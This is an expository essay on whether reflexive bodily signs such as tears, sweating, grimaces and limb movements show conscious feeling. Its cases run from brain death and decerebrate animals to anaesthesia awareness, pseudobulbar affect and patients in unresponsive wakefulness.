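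Autonomic responses can also occur without the brain's involvement. Grau and colleagues explain that a spinal injury can stop the brain from restraining the nerves that prepare the body for danger. A harmful stimulus below the injury may then cause heavy sweating and other signs of alarm, even though the person cannot feel that part of the body.

### Movements after brain death

Some patients move after brain death, the permanent loss of brain function. A ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood, so the spinal cord can survive. The patient's fingers may twitch, the toes may curl, or a leg may bend at the hip, knee and ankle when someone touches the foot.

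One of these movements is the Lazarus sign, named after the man Jesus raises from the dead in the Gospel of John. Both arms lift from the bed and may cross over the chest, sometimes soon after doctors disconnect the ventilator. Neurologists attribute the movement to the spinal cord and suspect that lack of oxygen or bending of the neck triggers it, though a relative might think the patient is struggling for air or reaching for help.

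Such movements do not contradict a diagnosis of brain death, because doctors test mainly for responses that need the brainstem. They check, for example, whether the pupils react to light and whether the patient tries to breathe when carbon dioxide in the blood rises. Unlike a raised arm, which looks more dramatic, a grimace in response to pressure on the brow would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis, because the nerves that move the face begin in the brainstem.

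### Sham rage and Woolf's rats

Animals that keep the brainstem show behaviour that looks far more emotional. In 1925 Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, from cats under anaesthetic. As the anaesthetic wore off, the cats lashed their tails, arched their backs, snarled, clawed and tried to bite. Their hair stood on end and their hearts raced. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage" because they assumed that a cat without a cortex could not feel angry.

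Philip Bard, who worked with Cannon, showed a few years later that the outbursts continued after he had removed much more of the brain, as long as the back of the hypothalamus remained. The hypothalamus is a region just above the brainstem that helps control hunger, body temperature and the autonomic nerves. When Bard cut below it, he could provoke only fragments of the display, such as a snarl or a swipe of the claws. These experiments located the brain regions that produce rage behaviour, but calling the rage "sham" assumed that the cats did not feel it, which nobody had tested.

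The neuroscientist Clifford Woolf studied rats that had lost parts of the brain including the cortex and the hypothalamus. Mason and Lavery report that when the rats were exposed to harmful stimuli, they pulled the limb away, cried out, turned towards the injury, and licked or bit it. They also tried to escape and sometimes attacked. An observer who saw only these few seconds would have good reason to think that the rats were in pain.

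But when Woolf removed the stimulus, the rats went straight back to grooming or sat quietly, "as if nothing had happened". Intact rats protect an injury by keeping still, continuing to lick the wound and avoiding the experimenter. Woolf saw none of this in the decerebrate rats. The immediate reactions therefore don't require the upper brain, though the later changes in behaviour after an injury apparently do.

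Other responses that might seem to show feeling also survive. Morphine makes decerebrate rats, and even spinal ones, slower to pull their tails away from harm, so the fact that a painkiller reduces a reaction is not strong evidence that pain caused it. Decerebrate chicks give distress calls when cold and contentment calls when warm. A decerebrate rat placed head-down on a slope turns uphill, as other rats do, but learns to stop if each turn brings a shock to the tail.

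Decerebrate rats did not learn a less automatic action, climbing onto a platform to escape from a tank of water. Rats that had lost only the cortex did learn it. They still had deeper structures such as the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. These results fit the idea that flexible learning needs parts of the upper brain, but the decerebrate rats might also have failed because they couldn't find the platform or coordinate the climb.

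### Whether these animals really feel nothing

Researchers use spinal and decerebrate animals as negative controls, which works only if the animals feel nothing. That assumption is much safer for spinal animals than for decerebrate ones. People with severed spinal cords report feeling nothing in their legs, and the injury leaves the rest of their experience intact. Any consciousness below the injury would have to exist without affecting anything the person feels or says.

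No person with an equivalent injury can tell us whether a decerebrate rat experiences anything. Mason and Lavery defend the assumption that it does not by arguing that mammals and birds seem to need the upper brain for any experience. They acknowledge that not everyone agrees, and they find the behaviour of these animals disturbing.

Woolf's comparison also leaves open whether the rats felt pain. A rat that felt pain only during the stimulus, and forgot it immediately afterwards, would also go back to grooming. To guard a wound, the brain must keep some trace of the injury, and the operation may have removed that ability without removing momentary pain. The rats' later indifference to the injury is some evidence against lasting pain, but weaker evidence against pain that ends with the pinch.

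### Merker's case for experience in the brainstem

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support experience without the cortex. He reasoned that to decide what to do next, an animal must combine information about its surroundings, its body's needs and the movements it can make. Hunger makes food more attractive, but a nearby predator may make hiding more urgent. Merker proposed that consciousness is this combined information, and that feelings contribute the information about what matters to the animal.

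Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that Merker gave a particularly important role to the superior colliculus. This part of the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, combines information from several senses and helps to turn the eyes and head towards objects. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a 2017 European assessment of pregnant livestock, describes Merker's wider system, which runs from the colliculus to the hypothalamus. On this view, the cortex adds detail to experience but is not its source.

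Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which the two halves of the upper brain are completely or almost completely missing and a sac of fluid fills the space (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014, *Hydranencephaly*). The midbrain usually survives.

Merker joined an online support group for parents and carers of these children and read more than 26,000 messages. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and filmed four hours of the children, who were between ten months and five years old. He reported that they smiled and laughed when they were enjoying themselves, and cried, fussed or arched their backs when they were not. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his conclusion that his observations agreed with an earlier study by Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who examined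 four such children at home and judged all four conscious.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) describes an argument by a philosopher named Smith, who notes that some of the children respond with more feeling to their main carer than to strangers. He infers that these children have experiences but cannot use them in thought as other people do. The preference is better evidence than a smile at a loud noise or a tickle, because it depends on what the child has learned about a particular person. It is not decisive, since decerebrate animals can also learn simple associations.

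LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, replies that Merker has shown only that such children are awake and responsive. Hospital doctors use "conscious" in this sense when they check whether a patient opens their eyes or follows a face. LeDoux is right that the standard examination doesn't show whether the child feels anything, but the same would be true of any infant, since no infant can describe a feeling.

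Another reply is that the children may have some working cortex. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* (2014) notes that part of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, may survive. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) cites scans of children discussed in this debate that show a remnant of the frontal lobe. Researchers could test this by comparing children with different amounts of surviving cortex. If responsiveness did not depend on how much cortex survived, the remnants would be a poor explanation for it.

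Evidence from brain stimulation and injury is more direct but hard to interpret. Stimulating the brainstem can cause intense emotions, and damage to its upper part can put a person in a coma. Merker's theory would explain both findings. But *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020) reports that most researchers regard the upper brainstem as an "enabling condition" that keeps the brain awake so that experience can arise elsewhere. People who report emotions after brainstem stimulation also have a cortex, which the stimulation may affect. The 2020 review calls Merker's view a minority position that the evidence does not rule out.

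*The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012) defends a view like Merker's with the case of a man who had lost the insula, a region of cortex, on both sides of the brain. According to one theory, the insula is essential to having a self, yet the man insisted that he had one and joked with his interviewer. His case is evidence against that theory but not against the importance of the cortex in general, since he still had the rest of his cortex.

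Blindsight is a more serious problem for Merker. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part or all of their field of view, but they can still avoid obstacles and guess correctly which way an object is moving. Their superior colliculus is usually intact, so it can apparently guide their movements without giving them any sight they can report. A supporter of Merker could answer that the midbrain has a simple visual experience that the cortex cannot access. That answer has the same weakness as the claim that the spinal cord is conscious, which Huxley could not refute, because both propose an experience that cannot be reported.

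*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) also argues that the evidence shows human experience requires the cortex. It notes that Merker first cited a group of active, responsive rats as animals without a cortex, but later reported that they had lost everything above the midbrain. If those rats felt anything, the midbrain alone would be enough for experience. However, their behaviour cannot show that they did, because whether such behaviour is evidence of feeling is in dispute.

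The children also differ from Woolf's rats, so a decerebrate rat might not be conscious even if all the children are. The children usually keep the thalamus and other deep structures that the rats had lost, and their brains developed without a cortex from before birth, so the brainstem may have taken on functions that it does not have in an adult rat.

Mason and Lavery report that researchers must anaesthetise an animal that has lost only its cortex before operating on it again, but generally regard a decerebrate animal as unable to feel pain and in no need of anaesthetic. If Merker is right, some decerebrate animals may feel these operations, at least when the midbrain is intact. His theory gives no such reason to worry about the headless frog, because its spinal cord is not connected to a superior colliculus or a hypothalamus.

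## Tears, sweat and pulse in patients under general anaesthesia

A surgical patient may be able to report what they felt, either after the operation or, with some preparation, during it. Doctors can therefore compare tears and a racing pulse with the patient's own answers, which nobody can do for a decerebrate rat or a sponge.

Anaesthetists came to depend on signs such as tears, sweat and pulse because of muscle relaxants. These drugs stop nerves from signalling to muscles, which slackens the abdomen for the surgeon and makes it easier to pass a breathing tube into the windpipe. They do not relieve pain or make anyone unconscious. A fully paralysed patient who wakes during surgery cannot show it by moving or even opening an eye.

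Paralysis also hides most of the signs that earlier anaesthetists used. The American doctor Arthur Guedel had drawn up a chart for judging the depth of ether anaesthesia from breathing, eye movements, pupils and reflexes such as swallowing. According to Robb (1988), in *Towards the Definition, Measurement and Assessment of the Anaesthetic State*, Guedel accepted that the chart was accurate in only about 90% of cases, and it did not suit drugs other than ether. Relaxants leave blood pressure, heart rate, sweating and tears largely intact, so anaesthetists used these autonomic responses instead.

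### The PRST score

John Evans and a colleague in Oxford combined the four signs into the PRST score, named after pressure, rate, sweating and tears. *Patient Monitoring Apparatus* (Evans and Wise, 1986), a patent for equipment to calculate the score, gives the following rule, which uses the patient's own earlier readings for comparison.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
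| Systolic blood pressure | Less than 15 mmHg above normal | 15 to 30 mmHg above | More than 30 mmHg above |
| Heart rate | Less than 15 beats a minute above normal | 15 to 30 beats above | More than 30 beats above |
| Sweat | None | Skin moist to the touch | Visible beads |
| Tears | No excess in the open eye | Excess in the open eye | Overflow from closed eyelids |

The total runs from 0 to 8, and a high score suggests that the anaesthetic is too light. If a patient's blood pressure rises from 120 to 140 during surgery, the pulse rises from 70 to 90, and the skin feels moist, the score is 3. If tears also gather in the open eye, the score is 4. Robb's guide counts 2 to 4 as acceptable, but Medical Algorithms, an online reference for clinical scores, treats the anaesthetic as too light at any score above 3.

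Evans and Wise say that the total is much more reliable than any one sign. It should help when a drug masks only one sign. But pulse, blood pressure and sweating all depend on the sympathetic nerves, the branch of the autonomic system that prepares the body for danger. Points for these three signs are therefore not independent evidence that the patient is awake.

The score is still in use. *Comparison of Depth of Anaesthesia* (2026) uses data from 60 patients to compare it with the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity.

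### Where tears come from

Each eye has a lacrimal gland above it that makes tears. When smoke or dry air irritates the surface of the eye, the trigeminal nerve carries a signal to the brainstem. Cells there signal the gland through fibres of the facial nerve, and the gland releases tears that wash the eye. This reflex does not pass through the cortex.

Emotional tears start in parts of the upper brain that are active in sadness, joy or pain. These regions act on the same brainstem cells as a dry eye does, and those cells use the same nerve fibres to reach the same gland. A tear on a patient's cheek therefore does not show whether an emotion or a dry eye caused it. Because this final pathway is shared, brain damage can also cause crying without sadness.

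A patient's eyes may water during surgery for several ordinary reasons. The lids may not close fully, and the eyes may water because their surface dries out. Robb points out that wiping away tears can cause more. Blinking normally pushes tears into a duct that drains to the nose, so when a patient lies flat and does not blink, tears may pool in the eye even if the gland is making no more than usual.

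Surgery can cause the other signs even when the patient has no awareness. Signals from a cut reach the spinal cord and brainstem, which can raise the pulse and blood pressure by reflex. Blood loss and changes in carbon dioxide affect both too. Sweating varies with humidity, age and the position of the body.

Drugs also make the score harder to interpret. Beta-blockers, which many heart patients take, hold down the pulse and blood pressure. Atropine speeds the heart but dries up tears and sweat, because it blocks the chemical that nerves use to activate both kinds of gland. Even the muscle relaxants that make the score necessary can change it. Robb lists pancuronium and gallamine as raising pulse and blood pressure, and curare as lowering blood pressure. In one study he cites, a dose of the opioid alfentanil prevented the rise in heart rate when doctors inserted a breathing tube, but the patients'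 palms still sweated more.

### A hand that can still answer

In 1977 the British anaesthetist Michael Tunstall described a way to ask the patient directly. Pandit and Nimmo, who reviewed the isolated forearm technique for a national audit, explain how it works:

1. The anaesthetist puts a cuff around one arm and inflates it until no blood can flow past.
2. The relaxant goes into a vein elsewhere and paralyses the rest of the body, but cannot reach the muscles beyond the cuff.
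3. A small electrical stimulator confirms that the nerves and muscles of that hand still work.
4. The anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze. If the hand moves, a different command checks that the movement was an answer.
5. After about 20 minutes the cuff can come down, because little relaxant is left in the blood. It goes up again before any further dose.

Ian Russell, another British anaesthetist, used the technique in 1993 to test anaesthesia with midazolam, a sedative that also impairs memory, and alfentanil. During surgery, 72% of the patients responded to commands, and 20 patients signalled pain when asked. The PRST score was a poor guide to wakefulness. Pandit and Nimmo report that most episodes came without sweating, tears, or a rise in pulse or blood pressure, so the score would have stayed low while the patient was answering questions.

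Alfentanil may explain part of this failure, since it can suppress the heart's response. Midazolam and alfentanil are also an unusual combination for major surgery, so the 72% does not show how often patients wake under other anaesthetics. The result still counts against the score, because anaesthetists need it most when they have chosen the wrong drugs or too small a dose.

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) had responded at some point. They counted only movements in answer to a command or clear attempts to communicate, not random jerks. The figure is probably too high for ordinary surgery, because they considered 16 of the 34 drug regimens inadequate. Most of the studies were also of low quality.

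Later studies tested patients who were receiving their hospital's normal anaesthetic. Sanders and colleagues, in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), tested 260 adults at six sites just after the strong stimulus of having a breathing tube inserted. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of them squeezed a second time to report pain.

*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, an international study led by Richard Lennertz, found a higher rate of responses in younger patients, whose average age was 30. Of 338 patients, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. About half of those who responded indicated that they were in pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022).

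### How well the signs matched the answers

Autonomic signs seemed more informative in the patients tested by Sanders and colleagues than in Russell's. Half of those who responded showed signs of sympathetic activity, compared with 2.4% of those who did not respond. If both figures are right, the likelihood ratio is about 21, which would make the signs strong evidence that a patient could respond.

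That ratio may be unreliable. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference, but 50% against 2.4% in groups of 12 and 248 should give a p-value far below 0.001. One of the figures may be wrong, or may cover only some of the patients. The 50% is also a rough estimate because there were only 12 responders.

The other half of the responders showed no such signs. On the published figures, a calm pulse and dry skin would only halve the odds that a patient could respond. Anaesthetists have good reason to check the anaesthetic when they see the signs, but the absence of signs is little reassurance.

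Signs such as tears have sometimes revealed a real problem with the anaesthetic. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, describe a patient who began to shed tears six minutes after the breathing tube went in. A brain monitor also showed light anaesthesia, and the cause was a badly fitted syringe in the pump that delivered the drug. Chen and colleagues still warn that tears and sweating can occur without consciousness.

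### What the national audit found

Pandit and Nimmo wrote for the Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which collected reports from patients in the UK and Ireland who remembered being awake under anaesthesia. It is the largest study of its kind and covered about 2.8 million general anaesthetics.

Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo report in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, another chapter of the audit, that anaesthetists used relaxants in 46% of general anaesthetics, but that 107 of the 110 certain or probable cases of awareness (97%) involved them. The rate was about 1 in 8,000 with a relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without.

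To show that awareness can occur without autonomic signs, Pandit and colleagues turn to two earlier collections of cases:

| Collection | Cases | Fast pulse | High blood pressure | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoneim and colleagues, 2009 | 271 published cases | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Domino and colleagues, 1999 | 61 legal claims | 7% | 15% | 1.5% |

These percentages probably make the signs look less reliable than they are. When an anaesthetist notices a racing pulse and gives more of the drug, the patient may never wake fully, or may wake too briefly to remember it. Such cases are not collected, so those that are collected disproportionately lack warning signs. Russell's result does not have this bias, because he questioned the patients during the operation.

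Even a sign that correctly indicates awareness does not show what the patient feels. In one NAP5 case, staff accidentally left the anaesthetic vapour off when they moved an elderly patient into the operating theatre. They noticed high blood pressure at the first cut and turned the vapour back on. The patient had heard voices, felt agonising pain in the knee, and tried to shout and move. Other patients felt no pain but were terrified by the paralysis itself. NAP5 received 59 reports of paralysis alone and 26 of pain alone. One patient who knew that paralysis was part of the operation wasn't greatly worried by it, despite feeling pain. Pain and terror can both raise blood pressure, so staff could not have used it to tell these patients apart.

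### Awake at the time, with no memory afterwards

None of the 253 patients whom Sanders and colleagues questioned after surgery remembered anything from it, although some had reported pain during it. Lennertz says the young adults did not remember responding either. In the studies Linassi and colleagues combined, 30 of the 485 patients asked about memories had one.

Being conscious and forming a memory are separate processes, and many anaesthetics block memory at doses too low to make a person unresponsive. A patient who remembers nothing may therefore have felt nothing, or felt something and forgotten it. The same uncertainty applied to Woolf's decerebrate rats.

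Estimates of how often patients are aware depend heavily on which of the two a study measures.

| Method | What it detects | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients come forward (NAP5) | Memories that patients choose to report | 1 in 19,600 |
| Interviews after surgery (reviewed by Chen and colleagues) | Memories that patients report when asked | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Isolated forearm, adults (Sanders and colleagues) | Responses just after the tube goes in | 1 in 22 |
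| Isolated forearm, young adults (Lennertz and colleagues) | Responses just after the tube goes in | 1 in 9 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the patients differed and the last two studies tested only one stage of anaesthesia, but the gap between them is still too large to ignore. *Presumption of insensibility during general anaesthesia* (2023), an editorial on the study of young adults, contrasts that study's result with the public's belief that general anaesthesia prevents awareness of any stimulus.

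Older research often treated a lack of memory as a lack of awareness. Robb, for example, built a computer system that adjusted the anaesthetic to hold blood pressure near a target, and tested it on 57 women. One of his criteria for an adequate anaesthetic was that the patient did not remember the operation, and none of the women did. Their lack of recall is good evidence that they formed no lasting memory, but much weaker evidence that they were unconscious throughout.

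Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, distinguish three states a patient may be in. An unconscious patient has no experience. In disconnected consciousness, the patient has experiences, such as dreams, but does not perceive the surroundings. In connected consciousness, the patient does perceive them. Any of the three may leave no memory. The forearm technique can detect only connected consciousness, so a patient who does not move the hand could still be dreaming.

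### What a squeeze of the hand proves

A squeeze in answer to a command is much better evidence of awareness than a tear. The patient has to hear the words, understand them and make the right movement, and no known reflex in the spinal cord or brainstem can do that. The study of young adults also included nonsensical statements to check whether any speech would produce a movement. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the opposite (p = 0.049). This supports the view that most of the squeezes were answers, though the four exceptions suggest that a few were not.

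Jaideep Pandit, an Oxford anaesthetist who co-wrote both NAP5 chapters, accepts that the squeezes are real responses but doubts that they show ordinary wakefulness. He would expect someone who woke during an operation to wave or grab at something, but these patients rarely move the free hand unless a voice tells them to. Pandit calls their state "dysanaesthesia". He suggests that they can perceive speech but their perception has become detached from the surgery, and he predicts that any memory of the surgery would be largely neutral.

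The reports of pain count against this, because we would not expect about half of the responders to signal pain if their perception were fully detached from what doctors were doing to them. Pandit could reply that a drowsy patient who hears "squeeze again if you are in pain" might just be obeying the word "squeeze". Researchers could test this by asking some patients to squeeze again only if they are comfortable. The patients may also lie still for other reasons. Researchers prepare them to answer commands, not to signal distress unprompted, and a sedated person may feel pain without having the initiative to act on it.

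Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024), in *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers and applied a painful stimulus before asking them questions. Ten responded by squeezing a hand. Brain scans showed that the thalamus was more strongly connected to the default mode network in these ten than in the other fifteen. The default mode network is a group of brain regions often active during inward-looking thought. The stronger connection fits the idea that the responders were conscious, but it could also reflect the hearing and movement that a response requires.

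### Movement with and without a relaxant

Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, finds it puzzling that lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant often jerk a limb or grimace when the surgeon cuts, yet nobody has reported one moving on command. Two trials, with 300 patients in total, tested for such a response and found none. The pattern is reversed in patients tested with the forearm technique.

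| Anaesthetic | Relaxant | Movement during surgery | Movement on command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Any | No | No |
| Too light | Whole body | Impossible | Impossible |
| Light | None | Common | Never reported |
| Light | Everywhere but one forearm | Rare | Common |

Pandit explains the difference with the idea of an efference copy. When the lower parts of the brain send a motor signal to the muscles, they also send a copy to the cortex. Feedback from the muscles and skin then shows whether the movement took place. If it did, the cortex has nothing to correct and need not become more active. If the body does not move, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger motor signals that also fail. On this theory, a relaxant both hides awareness and contributes to it, because a paralysed patient's failed attempts to move help to wake them. A patient with one free forearm is roused enough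 to understand a command, and moving the hand then stops the arousal from building further.

The jerks and grimaces of an unparalysed patient would then be signs that the patient is less likely to wake, although an onlooker might take them for distress. One NAP5 patient sat up on the operating table before surgery and tried to grab the surgeon, and the anaesthetist quickly gave more of the drug. Afterwards the patient reported only a dream of sitting up in the operating theatre, so some experience probably accompanied the movement, though not a clear awareness of being in surgery.

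Pandit constructed the theory after the observations and concedes that it makes no testable prediction of its own. A single pattern of contrary cases could undermine it. Preparing forearm patients to expect commands might also explain why only they respond. The link between relaxants and awareness in NAP5 has a simpler explanation too. Paralysed patients cannot stir and so alert the anaesthetist to deepen the anaesthetic.

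Brain monitors have not yet solved the problem. Doctors usually aim for a bispectral index between 40 and 60 during surgery, but Pandit cites an experiment in which the index fell as low as 44 in fully awake volunteers who were given a muscle relaxant. The monitor measures electrical activity at the forehead, including activity from muscles, so paralysis can lower a conscious person's index into the range used for surgery.

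## Crying without sadness and crying without known awareness

A tear during surgery may come only from a dry eye. Some people with neurological disease sob, their faces wet and flushed, while feeling no sadness, and because they are awake, they can tell a doctor what they felt. Patients who stay unresponsive after a severe brain injury may also grimace, moan and shed tears, but they cannot say whether they feel anything.

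### Pseudobulbar affect

Pseudobulbar affect causes sudden, uncontrollable fits of crying or laughing after brain damage. The fits are much stronger than the person's feelings would explain, or do not match them at all. De Faria Sousa and Espinosa (2025), in *Pseudobulbar Affect*, describe fits that last from seconds to minutes, stop abruptly and often come with tears, flushing and extra saliva. In 1837 Adolf Magnus described a patient who could not control crying and laughter after several strokes, and whose outbursts did not reflect the patient's feelings. The neurologist Wladimir Bechterew later compared the condition to urinary incontinence.

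Crying needs the face, voice, breathing and tear glands to act together, and circuits in the brainstem co-ordinate them. In 1924 the neurologist Kinnier Wilson proposed that the upper brain normally restrains these circuits, and that disease removes this restraint by damaging the pathways that run down to them. Finegan, Chipika and colleagues (2019) explain the evidence he used in *Pathological Crying and Laughing in Motor Neuron Disease*. Some patients cannot move their faces on request but still smile, laugh or cry when something affects them emotionally, so deliberate and emotional expressions must depend on partly separate pathways.

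Parvizi and colleagues raised two objections to Wilson's theory in 2001. If losing deliberate control released the crying, people who cannot move either side of the face at will should be especially prone to it, but they do not seem to be. Most patients with severe fits of laughing or crying can also imitate either one when asked, so they can still control those muscles deliberately. Parvizi and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adjusts emotional expression to the situation, much as it adjusts movement. The cortex sends it information about the situation through the pons, part of the brainstem. When damage interrupts this route, the response no longer fits the circumstances.

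Several findings support the newer theory. Some patients developed the condition from a cyst or tumour in the cerebellum, and in a study of crying after stroke, the most severe cases had damage on both sides of the pons. Doctors have also set off crying in a few people with Parkinson's disease by stimulating structures deep in the brain with implanted electrodes.

Some patients with the diagnosis do feel sad when they cry. Finegan and colleagues describe a range, from occasional crying that matches the person's mood but is too intense, to frequent crying unrelated to mood. A strict definition from 1969 includes only outbursts that do not fit the situation or the person's feelings, while newer definitions cover the whole range. Most prevalence estimates therefore do not show how many people cry without feeling sad.

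### Telling it from depression, and counting cases

Someone who often bursts into tears may have depression or pseudobulbar affect, and doctors distinguish them partly by the person's mood between crying fits. In depression, crying is part of a lasting low mood, often with poor sleep and a loss of pleasure. People with pseudobulbar affect may be in a normal mood a minute later, and often describe embarrassment and frustration at the outburst instead of sadness. Antidepressants may reduce the fits of pseudobulbar affect within days but usually take weeks to relieve depression. A patient can have both, which makes diagnosis harder, although most studies of motor neuron disease have found no significant association between them.

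This diagnosis relies heavily on the patient's own account. That account seems fairly trustworthy in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the best-known form of motor neuron disease, because patients and their carers largely agree about the symptoms.

Motor neuron disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Finegan and colleagues estimate that a quarter to half of patients have pathological crying or laughing. In one study, the rate was 39% when the disease mainly affected the nerve cells that carry signals down from the brain, 29% in typical ALS, and 10% when it mainly affected the cells that connect the brainstem and spinal cord to the muscles. We would expect this pattern if damaged connections within the brain cause the crying.

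The largest survey, *PRISM* (Brooks, Crumpacker and colleagues, 2013), covered 5,290 American patients with any of six neurological conditions. It used a questionnaire scored from 7 to 35 and counted a score of 13 or more as a sign of pseudobulbar affect. About 45% of the patients with ALS reached that score, as did about 46% of those with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the insulation of nerve fibres.

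The multiple sclerosis figure is much less informative than it looks. In an earlier test on 90 patients with the disease, a cut-off of 13 picked out 96% of those diagnosed with pseudobulbar affect, but also 45% of those without it. If the same error rates applied in the survey, nearly half the patients would have reached 13 even if none had the condition. The questionnaire is more accurate in ALS, where the same cut-off picks out 84% of people with the condition and 19% of those without it. Those rates would imply that about 40% of the ALS patients had it, which agrees with Finegan and colleagues' estimate.

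### Tearfulness after limbic encephalitis

Autoimmune limbic encephalitis is an inflammation of brain regions involved in memory and emotion, especially the hippocampus. Doctors in Oxford noticed that many of their patients cried easily long after the acute illness. In *Pathologic tearfulness after limbic encephalitis*, Argyropoulos, Moore and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 of these patients, typically about five years after the first symptoms. Half said that minor things now moved them to tears, which was unlike them before the illness. None of the 38 reported uncontrolled laughter.

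The tearful patients were no more depressed, anxious or forgetful than the others, which counts against the idea that they cried because they were unhappy about their memory problems. As a group, the patients scored higher for depression than healthy people, though none was severely depressed. Among the 25 patients who returned questionnaires, crying and depression were only weakly related (correlation 0.24, p = 0.28). A sample this small could miss a modest link, but depression clearly does not account for most of the difference.

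Brain scans gave a more promising explanation. The tearful patients had less tissue at the front of the right hippocampus, and its activity was less closely linked to a region at the back of the brain that responds to other people's suffering. They also had unusual activity in the pons.

These patients usually cried for a reason. They named sad news stories, other people's tears, and children or animals in distress or showing affection. They therefore felt the kind of emotion that their crying suggested, but less strongly. Argyropoulos and colleagues suspect that the illness may have increased the patients' empathy, in which case their feelings may have grown stronger too. The empathy questionnaire showed no increase, but the researchers think it may be poor at detecting one.

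Someone who sees a stranger crying can thus misjudge what the stranger feels or how strongly. But all the people with pseudobulbar affect or limbic encephalitis in these studies were conscious, so they are negative controls for sadness but not for sentience, and their tears cannot show how often a body cries without any feeling. The crying also distresses many of them, and some avoid company because of it. An observer who took the tears as a sign of suffering might therefore be right, though the suffering would result from the crying rather than cause it.

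### Patients who are awake but unresponsive

A patient in a coma cannot be woken. Some patients later open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness, and formerly called it the vegetative state. They diagnose a minimally conscious state if a patient shows limited but definite signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes.

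Patients in unresponsive wakefulness may groan or grimace when a nurse does something that would normally hurt, and some cry. Many clinicians class these reactions as reflexes because the brainstem and other deep structures can produce them. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*, a 2023 review, traces this view to a task force of American medical societies, which held that a grimace does not require conscious perception. A patient whose only possible sign of awareness is a grimace can therefore still be diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness. In 1994 the task force also described patients in a persistent vegetative state as "unaware and insensate".

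Pseudobulbar affect shows that brainstem circuits can produce convincing sobs without the matching emotion, which makes it more plausible that crying and grimacing in vegetative patients are reflexes. The diagnosis of a vegetative state isn't evidence for this explanation, because doctors don't count grimacing as a sign of awareness when they make the diagnosis. It would therefore be circular to argue that grimacing must be unfelt because vegetative patients do it.

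Brain scans provide evidence that does not depend on that definition. *Can they Feel?* (Graham, 2018) describes a study in which Steven Laureys and colleagues gave strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm of 15 patients in unresponsive wakefulness. In every patient, the shocks activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the first area of cortex that receives signals from the body. The activity went no further, and this area was disconnected from the regions that most researchers think consciousness requires. In another study, of seven patients, the shocks also activated areas associated with the unpleasantness of pain, though again without the usual connections between regions. These results make ordinary pain unlikely if consciousness depends on such connections. They are weaker evidence against pain if, as Merker thinks, the upper brainstem can support experience.

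*Pain Perception in Disorder of Consciousness* (Calabrò, Pignolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that some patients have recovered and described vivid memories of pain. Such accounts show that some people with a disorder of consciousness feel pain, but not that a patient felt it while in unresponsive wakefulness, because the memory may date from a later stage when awareness had begun to return.

### The case for taking the grimace seriously

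Wade and Hanrahan (2025), in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, accept that groans and grimaces are automatic, but argue that they probably accompany an unpleasant experience. In their view, the patient feels something bad while the stimulus lasts, attaches no meaning to it and forgets it immediately. They point out that the brainstem and midbrain networks that process harm are extensive and often survive when the cortex is badly damaged, and that painkillers can reduce the reactions.

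The argument from painkillers is weak, since morphine also dampens the reactions of rats whose spinal cords have been cut off from their brains. The survival of the deep networks matters only if they can produce a feeling by themselves, which is the point in dispute. Wade and Hanrahan are more cautious about tears, because tears can also collect when the eye doesn't drain properly.

Hawkins (2026), a doctor who cares for patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, writes in *Can she hear me?* that grimacing and crying are "thought by many to be subcortical reflexes". She argues that the matter is less settled than this suggests, partly because researchers disagree about which brain structures pain requires and because doctors often give the wrong diagnosis. Graham cites studies in which about 43% of patients with this diagnosis showed signs of awareness when examined repeatedly. Wade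 and Hanrahan reject a 40% error rate, because a patient's alertness naturally varies and the categories have no sharp boundaries. On either account, a single examination is a poor basis for deciding that a patient feels nothing.

Hawkins concludes that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, because wrongly treating a conscious person as unconscious is worse than the opposite mistake. This is a good reason for caution at the bedside, but it is not evidence that a particular grimace is accompanied by feeling, because it concerns how bad each mistake would be, not how often it occurs.

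### Following commands without moving

Asking these patients to imagine doing something has given stronger evidence that some of them are conscious. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put a 23-year-old woman in a brain scanner, five months after an injury had left her in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, reports that each request increased blood flow in the same regions as in healthy volunteers.

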